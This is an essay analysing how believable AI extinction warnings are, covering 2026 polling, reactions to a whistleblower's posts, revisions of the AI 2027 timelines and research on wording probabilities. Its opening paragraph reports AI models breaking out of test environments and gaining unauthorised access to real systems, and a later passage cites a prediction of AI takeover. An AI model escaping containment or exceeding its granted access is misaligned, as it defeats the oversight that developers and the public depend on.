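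One explanation is that AI had given people a reason to be afraid. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, Garfinkle (2026) thought the message was much the same as before but people were now "far more afraid". The focus groups' reaction to the Hugging Face incident supports this.

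Another is anger over data centers, the huge buildings full of computers that run AI. Data centers were not a political issue when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about AI's risks. Lichtenberg cites three trackers that found opinion turning against them in February and March 2026. By September, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices, and in polls, at least 71% opposed a data center in their own area. People who resent AI companies over their electricity bills may share a post that attacks those companies, whether or not they expect AI to kill them. So this anger explains Coxon's reach better than it explains belief in his warning.

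In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) argues that the decisive difference was how Coxon's colleagues reacted. Evan Hubinger's endorsement was the most striking. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called the account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution". On September 13, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

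Colleagues can confirm that fears are common inside a company, which outsiders can't check. But their replies can explain only part of the reach of Coxon's posts, given the order of events. The posts had passed 100 million views before Amodei spoke, so his agreement did not cause the initial surge. Hubinger replied within hours, but a popular post is also more likely to attract replies from senior people. Coxon had help from the press as well. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. As paddo points out, arranging publicity in advance is normal and doesn't make the colleagues' statements less true. The comparison with the earlier resignations is less fair, though, unless Leike and Sharma had similar help.

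Most of the recovery in worry about extinction had happened by June 2025, so neither the summer's incidents nor the data centers can explain it. A better explanation may be that people were learning more about AI as it improved. In December 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. In April 2023, concern was 63% among people who often used AI tools and 37% among those who never did. But use of AI was presumably also growing in 2023 and 2024, when concern fell, so this is at best part of the explanation.

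### Did people believe it because others did?

Lichtenberg also offers what he calls a less comfortable explanation, the availability cascade. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use this term for a process in which a claim, true or false, seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. The process resembles the illusory truth effect, except that people who find the claim plausible then repeat it to others.

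A related process, the information cascade, can fool even careful listeners. Suppose people speak one after another about whether a technology is dangerous. Each has private evidence that is right two times out of three, and each hears the earlier speakers. They all start by thinking danger and safety are equally likely. If the first two people say "dangerous", a third should put the chance of danger at 80% before looking at her own evidence. If her evidence points to safety, she should still put it at 67%, so she too says "dangerous". Everyone after her is in the same position and says the same.

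After a thousand people have agreed, a listener still has only the first two people's evidence and should stay 80% confident. With these numbers, one in five such chains would settle on the wrong answer. A listener who treated the thousand statements as independent would be almost certain.

Most people who shared Coxon's post in September probably had no evidence of their own about superintelligence, so the number of shares is very weak evidence about the danger. His colleagues are different because they knew things about their companies that the public did not. According to paddo, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz described the episode as a preference cascade, in which people reveal beliefs they already held because others have made it safer to do so. Coxon himself had written that executives choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private.

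If Mowshowitz is right, the replies were good evidence of what people at the companies had believed all along. They were weaker evidence that those beliefs were correct, because the colleagues had not formed them independently. A listener who already knew about Hinton, the extinction statement and the staff letter should have revised their view of the companies more than their view of the danger.

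Lichtenberg's account also suggests that the earlier warnings achieved something. He uses the Overton window, the range of positions that politicians can safely hold, which can shift as people repeat ideas that once seemed extreme. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Three years of repetition may have bored some listeners while making it easier for a senator to say this, and a poll of the public would not measure the second effect.

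### Did the fear last?

Polls after Coxon's post found that concern was high. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a Politico poll in which most people accepted that AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) put the share who saw at least a moderate risk at about two thirds. "Terrified" overstates this, since people can see a moderate risk without being frightened by it.

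At the end of September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That is 28 points higher than YouGov's 45% in April, but some of the gap reflects differences between the polls rather than any alarm Coxon caused. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents had no opinion, whereas 18% of YouGov's were not sure. Counting only the people who gave YouGov a definite answer raises its figure to 54%, which removes about a third of the gap. The wording probably accounts for some of the rest, because YouGov asked about the actual end of the human race and Quinnipiac only about a threat to its survival.

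In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found 80% concerned about AI, but that figure isn't directly comparable with September's 73%. The March question was about AI in general, and people can worry about AI for many reasons other than survival. On a question that Quinnipiac did repeat, 53% said in September that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Even the most widely seen warning so far seems to have had little effect on what people expected from AI in everyday life.

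In another poll, published by the Associated Press and the research center NORC on October 8, a month after Coxon's post, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, including about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Concern about AI was still widespread a month later, but the poll doesn't show how much of it the episode had caused or whether it would last through several quiet months. The fall between 2023 and 2024 is a reason to expect some of the fear to fade.

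### Do people trust the speakers?

Many Americans who worry about AI do not trust the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% of Americans must have been both concerned and distrustful.

A person may think AI is dangerous partly because they distrust the people who control it. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Distrust of company leaders could therefore make some warnings more believable, especially those that blame the companies, but it could also make people doubt warnings from the leaders themselves. Quinnipiac asked only about trust in general, so its result doesn't show how many people think Amodei is lying when he says that AI could be catastrophic.

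Critics have accused AI companies of using fear to advertise. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still help the speaker's business. Investors have put enormous sums into AI, and saying that it could end civilisation implies that it is very powerful. He writes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the industry itself has imposed the extinction story.

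Amodei said in an interview that he expected his company's AI systems to be "quite scary" within six months to a year (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*). A regulator might take this as a warning, while an investor might take it as a promise that the product is about to improve enormously.

The theory that AI warnings are a sales pitch is more convincing about investors than about customers. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promised benefits such as efficiency and empowerment. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, companies would presumably use it in their commercials. Fear also works against the companies, since those that keep telling people their product is deadly can expect more demands for independent safety standards. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies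 to meet such standards even if this slowed development.

A listener who suspects a sales pitch can ask what the speaker lost by giving the warning. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the speaker really fears extinction. If an insincere speaker would be half as likely as a sincere one to give the same warning, hearing it should raise the listener's estimate to 46%. If speakers lose so much by giving the warning that an insincere one would be only a tenth as likely to give it, the estimate should rise to 81%.

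By this test, Coxon was more credible than the head of a company. He left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). He did gain fame, so his motives may not have been pure, but quitting would be an odd way to advertise Anthropic. Sam Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns, which is also some evidence of sincerity. But less than four months of the year were left, so his statement committed the company only to a short delay.

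Amodei gave up less by agreeing with Coxon. Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving what AI models can do. In an essay published the day before the CNN interview, Amodei wrote that pacing AI development "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He accepted Coxon's account of the danger but not the remedy that would have hurt his own company most. He may have good reasons, such as a belief that less careful companies would take the lead, and paddo notes that Coxon described the same belief when explaining why he left. But a listener can't easily tell whether a chief executive holds that belief sincerely or because it is convenient.

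Other critics questioned Coxon's knowledge. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, points out that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, not on AI safety. These are fair reasons to doubt his competence on some questions. On the question of competence, Hubinger's agreement matters more than anything Coxon gave up, because Hubinger's job is to study whether AI can be controlled.

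Trust in companies also did not simply track worry about AI. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2024 and slightly higher than in 2023. The share who thought AI did more harm than good was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023. The repeated YouGov and Gallup questions do not measure whether people believe the scientists who warn of extinction. To measure whether their credibility is eroding, a pollster would need to ask each year how honest and how knowledgeable people think those scientists are, with separate questions about scientists who work for AI companies and those who do not.

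### Believing a warning but caring more about other things

Even people who say that AI will probably end humanity rarely treat it as a leading political issue. In the mid-2026 poll that Jain presented, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, and 25% thought so but did not put AI among their two most important issues. The remaining 2% or so make up roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among all other voters, about one in eighteen put AI in their top two. Rounding makes these fractions imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made hardly any difference to whether voters ranked AI that highly.

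Some people probably don't really believe what they tell pollsters, just as many of those who in 2023 were concerned about an alien invasion can't have given it much thought. But others may sincerely expect AI to end humanity, just not for a hundred years. Still others may see nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *The Terminator*, in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

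People can give AI a low priority and still support action on it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Support for caution goes back to at least April 2023, when between 57% and 61% of people in YouGov's second poll supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on the wording. Support barely rose when the question mentioned the pause letter and its fears, and barely fell when it added the critics' reply.

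A politician reading these polls in the summer of 2026 could reasonably have concluded that voters would welcome an AI safety law but would not punish anyone for failing to pass one. Campaigners for a law therefore have less to gain from convincing more people that AI is dangerous than from getting those who already think so to care about it when they vote. Jain's poll predates Coxon's post by three months, so voters may have given AI higher priority since then. A pollster would have to repeat both of the poll's questions to find out, because a rise in the share who expect extinction would not show that voters' priorities had changed.

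## What happens when a predicted date for AI moves or passes?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is the most famous dated prediction about AI. It describes in detail how AI goes from fully automating computer programming to superintelligence over the course of 2027. That year has not begun, but people have already judged the prediction several times. White House officials said in 2025 that events had refuted the idea of imminent superhuman AI. In January 2026 newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for the possible end of humanity. In November 2026 he and his colleagues concluded that 2027 looked right after all.

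### A most likely year is not a deadline

The team defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. When the scenario came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, meaning each thought AGI was 50% likely to have arrived by his date. The mode, or single most likely year, was 2027.

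A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive and still think it will probably arrive later. Suppose he gives it a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. His median then falls in 2029, and he thinks there is a 75% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

The year in the title partly reflects when the team began writing. Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 when they started the first draft in January 2024, and he moved it to 2028 only two months before publication. The team considered shifting the story by a year but decided that this would take too long and change little. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the text to make it more engaging, suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".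 This means that AI would develop more slowly in about four out of five possible futures.

Most readers probably never saw these qualifications. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, and the point about the mode was in a footnote. In the foreword, the team called the story "one of many possible futures", but also called it "our best guess" and said that the goal was "predictive accuracy". Even a careful reader could have taken the title for a deadline. In November 2025 the team added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been only the most likely year.

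In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team had wanted a scenario that played events all the way through because it knew of no good ones. Such a scenario needs dates, which look far more certain in a story than in a probability distribution.

### How the dates moved

The table shows how the two men's median forecasts for AGI changed. The April 2026 figures are approximate, because the team said only that the medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

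| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

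On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project, the organisation that Kokotajlo founded, released a new forecasting model with later dates than its previous one. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Other outlets ran similar stories.

In late January the AI Futures Project replied with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Some articles had implied that the team was once confident about 2027. Several had compared the old mode with a new median, or with the model's output at median settings, which made the delay look longer than it was. Several had also attributed the website's default forecast to Kokotajlo, though it used Lifland's more cautious assumptions. From his old median to his new one, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by about two and a half years. The team admitted that it had not reported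 its old medians or its new mode very prominently, so the confusion was partly its own fault.

The headlines also left out that Lifland's median date had moved 29 years closer between 2021 and April 2025. By January 2026 it had moved four years further away. Someone who read only that an expert had "delayed" his timeline would have got the long-term direction wrong.

Lifland's record suggests a different criticism, that for years he was too slow to shorten his timeline. Five revisions in a row moved his median earlier. A forecaster who takes full account of the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of his next revision, because if he could, he should already have made it. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would have gone the same way by luck about one time in 16, so the run is weak evidence.

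In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of its scenario's pace. The scenario had a leading AI company earning $18 billion a year, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. But it also had AI improving from 72% to 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. The team judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace. One possible exception was the prediction that chatbots would no longer misbehave as shockingly in ordinary use as they had in 2023 and 2024, because Elon Musk's chatbot Grok later praised Hitler in the "MechaHitler" episode.

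The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged by category to keep them from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The team's preference for the lowest figure counts in its favour, because it was grading itself and had an incentive to choose a higher one.

By April the dates were moving earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One reason for the change was new data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months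 instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the length an automated coder would need to handle, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because a new model had impressed him. At his new doubling time, this change alone brings the date about six months closer. A good part of the revision therefore came from an impression, although an experienced forecaster's impressions are some evidence.

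In August the team estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Some predictions were clearly wrong. China had not merged its AI projects into one, as the scenario described for mid-2026, and a survey the team was using showed no rise in the share of people who saw AI as an important issue. The team also announced that its future forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. This assumption makes the forecasts clearer, but harder to refute if governments or companies slow AI down.

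### "2027 after all"

The largest revision came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive.

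The update's authors all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slows development. A company that had one would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, and called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the most advanced AI development.

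Others thought this went too far. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so the central input was very uncertain. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR measured progress in automating AI research. People who expect AGI to take much longer usually grant that AI may automate this research, but they doubt that the resulting AI would quickly master everything else, because data from other fields is slow to collect. METR's report contains no evidence on that question.

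Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the scenario with internal OpenAI and Google figures on the length of real research tasks that their AI systems complete 80% of the time. The scenario's task lengths were more than 110 times too long for both companies. The same scenario can therefore be five months behind reality by one measure and far ahead of it by another. METR's estimate of overall speed is more relevant to when AI will start improving itself, but it involves much more guesswork than a record of completed tasks.

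*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz worried that some people were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thought many people now revising their forecasts should have done so months earlier, when AI companies were already describing the speed-up. His criticism, like Lifland's five revisions, suggests that people may wait too long to revise their forecasts and then do so all at once.

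### Declaring the warnings refuted

Critics were dismissing the warnings before 2027 arrived. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it disappointed many people who had expected a big step toward AGI. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "now effectively proven wrong". Both remarks appear in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the opening of an article for MIT Technology Review based on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety.

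None of the scenario's dates for superhuman AI had passed when they said this. GPT-5 had failed to live up to Sam Altman's claim that it felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every topic. Altman's company had oversold its own product, and officials held this against the people who were warning about the technology.

Most interviewees said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. They did not think this weakened their case. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote a book on controlling AI, said that it "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that a lot of people should be working on the problem even if AGI might take 30 years. She added that experts once expected AGI in many decades and now mostly expect it within about 20 years.

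Russell is right that the basic argument does not need a date. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, it will be dangerous whenever it arrives. But the proposed remedy often depends on when that will be. The November update calls for a pause because it forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and a government that believed AGI was 25 years away could reasonably fund research instead. A slipped date therefore weakens the case for acting immediately, but the reason for concern remains.

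Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised large language models, wants society to work much harder on AI safety and believes that 10 or 20 years would not be a lot of time to prepare. But in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who wanted to slow AI down sped it up by claiming that language models would soon change the world. He says these claims gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. He thinks this is part of the reason the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, was so aggressive when Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance and for drones that act without human control. Marcus also fears that, after these false alarms, nobody will listen when true AGI arrives.

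These two harms are hard to reconcile. If the government was seizing on AI because it believed the warnings, they had not lost their credibility. Perhaps Hegseth believed the claims about AI's power, while Sacks and Krishnan dismissed the predicted timing. A warning that AI will soon be enormously powerful can also convince people of its power without convincing them that it is dangerous. But the companies were making the same promises to investors, with far more money behind them, and Marcus offers no way to tell how much the warnings added.

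The mid-2025 forum post *Consider chilling out in 2028* discusses how repeated predictions that AGI is near affect the people who believe them. It predicts that in 2028 these people will say that timelines were a little longer than they thought but AGI is now really just around the corner. The post compares this with a Shepard tone, an illusion in which a sound seems to rise forever without getting any higher. Alarm makes sense in an immediate emergency, but people can't stay frightened for decades by a slow one. The post suggests that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels basically the same as it did in 2025.

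The first reply objected that most people with fairly short timelines expected AGI between about 2032 and 2037, so they would learn little from an uneventful 2028. This defends their forecasts well but does little for their public image, because the date that went viral was 2027. After the events of 2026, though, few people would say the situation feels the same as it did in 2025.

The post also raises a problem it does not solve. If *AI 2027* turns out wrong, its supporters could say that the scenario alarmed people enough to change the outcome. Forecasters can prevent this excuse by stating beforehand which events would show that a warning had worked, such as a law or agreement that actually limited the training of new models.

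### Who else got the future wrong?

Forecasters who expected slower progress have also missed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Readers had accused Todd of falling for hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but his own figures for the end of 2026 were also too low.

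The leaders of AI companies were the main group that expected too much. Todd calls their error small, because things they predicted within six months generally happened within six to 18 months. That may be small for a forecaster, but a listener who held them to the original date would have seen many of these predictions fail, with some taking three times as long as predicted.

The result also depends on the period and the measure. For 2025, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters had expected higher scores on AI tests than the models achieved. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster reviewed her own predictions for that year and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. In a survey that the AI Futures Project cites, forecasters underestimated AI companies' total revenue by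 about half. A campaigner could therefore have cited revenue to rebut a critic who used the 2025 test scores as evidence that AI was overhyped.

Some bold predictions failed. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, rates as mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year, but it did not.

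Sceptics made mistakes too, though fewer of them gave dates. In the summer of 2025 Marcus wrote that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting human scientists and technologists except in menial work "like autocomplete for coding", and that he could hardly find a field where language models truly acted on their own. By November 2026 METR was estimating that AI had greatly accelerated research at a leading company. Even Tadepalli, who doubts that superintelligence is near, thinks AI is automating AI research. Krishnan's judgement of "proven wrong" held up for little more than a year. Marcus's main claim, that AI would not overcome all its weaknesses within two or three years, could still be right, because that period runs to 2028.

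People took *AI 2027* seriously because of Kokotajlo's earlier record. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he published a scenario for the years through 2026. It got many things wrong but anticipated AI systems that reason step by step, American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Judging him only by whether AGI arrives in 2027 would ignore most of the evidence about how well he forecasts.

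### What failed prophecies did to believers

Critics sometimes compare people who predict AI catastrophe with religious groups whose predicted dates for the end of the world passed. The classic study of such a group is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had observers join a small group around Dorothy Martin, who expected a great flood in December 1954 and rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, when neither came, committed members believed more firmly and began to seek converts.

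In 2025 Thomas Kelly challenged this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, using newly available archives. He found that the group had been seeking converts well before the date, and that afterward it fell apart and stopped recruiting. The researchers had also interfered with the group, and Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority. If Kelly is right, the most famous evidence that a failed date makes believers more committed is unreliable. Some believers may still react this way. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844. When he did not, most of them gave up the prediction, but a few kept the date, decided that the event had taken place in heaven, and helped to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

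Kokotajlo's team has so far behaved differently. It pushed its dates back in 2025, when progress seemed slow, and brought them forward in 2026, when progress sped up. It also published its own misses. People protecting a belief from the evidence would have little reason to do either. But the team changed only its dates. It never suggested that slower progress made superintelligence less dangerous, though perhaps it had no reason to, since a slow year is evidence about timing.

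Research on prophecy also offers little evidence about credibility with the public. Festinger and Kelly wrote about people inside a group, and nobody would expect outsiders to have trusted Martin more after the flood did not come.

### What do people hold against a forecaster?

No experiment has tested how people react when an AI forecaster misses or revises a date, so the only evidence is a few episodes. They suggest that people respond mainly to whether the world seems to be heading where the forecaster said. Sacks and Krishnan dismissed the warnings after one disappointing product, before any predicted date had passed. When AI progress sped up in 2026, the same scenario became more believable although its dates had not changed. But Sacks and Krishnan are officials who oppose regulation, so they are not typical listeners and may have wanted a reason to dismiss the warnings.

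Revising a forecast seems to damage credibility less. The press treated Kokotajlo's later dates as a retreat, but he testified before a US Senate subcommittee eight months later, on September 30, 2026. The wider public hardly seems to have reacted. In YouGov's polls, Americans were no less concerned about AI ending humanity in April 2026 than in June 2025, although disappointment over GPT-5 and the headlines about a delay both came in between. Most Americans had probably never heard of Kokotajlo's team, so the polls can rule out only a large effect on worry.

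There is even less evidence about what happens when predicted dates pass, but several are now close. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Before the latest acceleration, an analysis from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the chance of this at about 6%, although it gave Anthropic some credit for making a checkable prediction. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, went further than any company and said that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, as Mowshowitz reports.

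The AI Futures Project has also put more of its credibility at risk. Until November, it could truthfully tell critics that 2027 was only the most likely year and that its medians were later. In the update, every author expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If none appears that year, the miss would count against them much more heavily, just as a failed 90% prediction damages trust in a speaker more than a failed 10% one. Their only fair excuse would be that companies or governments had deliberately slowed AI down, and people would then argue about whether the slowdown was large enough to explain the miss.

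## Do probabilities and graded scales hold up better than strong words?

Speakers who give a date for an event say when they expect it, but not how sure they are. To convey that, they have to give a probability, either in words such as "likely" or in numbers. Most public warnings about AI use vague words, such as "a real risk" in the July 2026 staff letter and "a real possibility" from Bernie Sanders.

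### What readers hear in "likely"

The IPCC tries to make such words precise by defining them. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether the definitions work. They showed 223 people sentences based on an IPCC report and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the intended probability. Some readers had no guide to the terms, while others could open the IPCC's definitions with a click. The table shows how many gave a range entirely within the official one.

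| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Readers without the definitions | Readers with the definitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5% | 8% |

Readers almost always took the IPCC's probability words to mean values closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A later survey, with almost 11,000 responses, found the same tendency in 17 languages (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Most people took "very likely" to mean about 70%, according to Fordham University.

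Printing the numbers beside the words helped, and it doubled the share of readers who understood the most extreme terms as intended. But Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for SciDev.Net that even then, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the definitions. Budescu told them that readers' views about the climate may have influenced their answers. He also recommends changing the definitions to fit ordinary usage. When he and his colleagues derived new ranges from Americans' answers, about 40% of Australian and British readings fitted them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges.

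The same word can also mean very different things in different tasks. In one kind of experiment, people see a chart of how far past floods reached and complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tend to pick a distance that no flood on the chart reached, as if "unlikely" meant "never". But when researchers in another study asked what percentage "unlikely" stood for, the average answer was 48%.

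People's existing beliefs about an event also affect how they interpret a stated probability. According to Patt and Schrag (2003) in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, people take a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid. Using numbers does not entirely remove this effect. Patt and Schrag cite an experiment in which people told of a 30% chance of catching malaria on a trip interpreted it differently depending on whether the destination was Calcutta or Honolulu.

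For AI, these problems are probably worse. Nobody has defined "a real risk", and listeners disagree far more about superintelligence than about London rain.

### After an apparent miss

If numbers are clearer, they might also protect a speaker's credibility when events seem to prove him wrong. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, had 291 people read about an erupting volcano. An expert described the chance that lava would travel 3.5 kilometres as "unlikely", as a "20% likelihood", or as both, in either order. Participants rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the expert seemed, then rated him again after learning that the lava had travelled that far.

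The expert lost credibility in every version, least when he gave only a number and most when he gave only a word. He lost significantly more with "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than with the number alone. In two further experiments, with 243 and 246 people and forecasts of floods and forest fires, a range such as 10–30% preserved credibility as well as a single figure did. But the format did not affect whether people would evacuate, and it had no overall effect on what they would pay for insurance.

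The expert in these stories had played down an event that then happened, so the result applies better to a company that calls an AI accident "unlikely" shortly before having one than to people who state a p(doom). People who warn about extinction may instead look wrong if nothing happens. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2017) tested a "likely" event that did not happen and found that numbers gave the speaker no advantage.

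*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) compared forecasts made in words with forecasts made in numbers. Participants, 258 in one experiment and 601 in another, imagined acting on a financial adviser's forecast that a share was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or had a low or high percentage chance of doing so. They then learned how the share had done and rated the adviser.

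| Forecast | What happened | More credible format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low probability | The share rose | Number |
| Low probability | The share fell | Word |
| High probability | The share rose | No clear difference |
| High probability | The share fell | No clear difference |

Collins and Mandel explain this by which outcome a phrase draws attention to. "Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, and sounds like advice not to buy. "A 20% chance" means much the same but draws attention to the event happening. People seemed to judge the adviser by whether the advice they inferred had turned out well. Once the researchers accounted for this, the numerical accuracy of the forecast made no further difference to his credibility.

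A "10% chance of extinction" also draws attention to extinction. If ten quiet years follow, many listeners may count the forecast as a mistake, even though it gave that outcome a 90% chance. "Extinction is unlikely" would seem more accurate in hindsight, but hardly anyone would hear it as a warning. Forecasting a share price is very different from forecasting human extinction, so the size of this effect for AI is unknown. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a low number will automatically protect the speaker.

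Whether a forecast points toward an event happening or not happening also matters when the forecast is given in words. *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty* (Jenkins and Harris, 2018), a conference poster, reports an experiment with 436 people in which a flood failed to reach a predicted distance. An expert who had said there was a "good chance" of it reaching that distance lost more credibility than one who had called this "not entirely definite". A difference in meaning could explain part of the gap, since people in a pilot study took the phrases to mean 80% and 70%. But in a later paper (2020), Jenkins and Harris again found lower credibility when a phrase pointed one way and events went the other, even when the forecast had made that outcome the more probable one.

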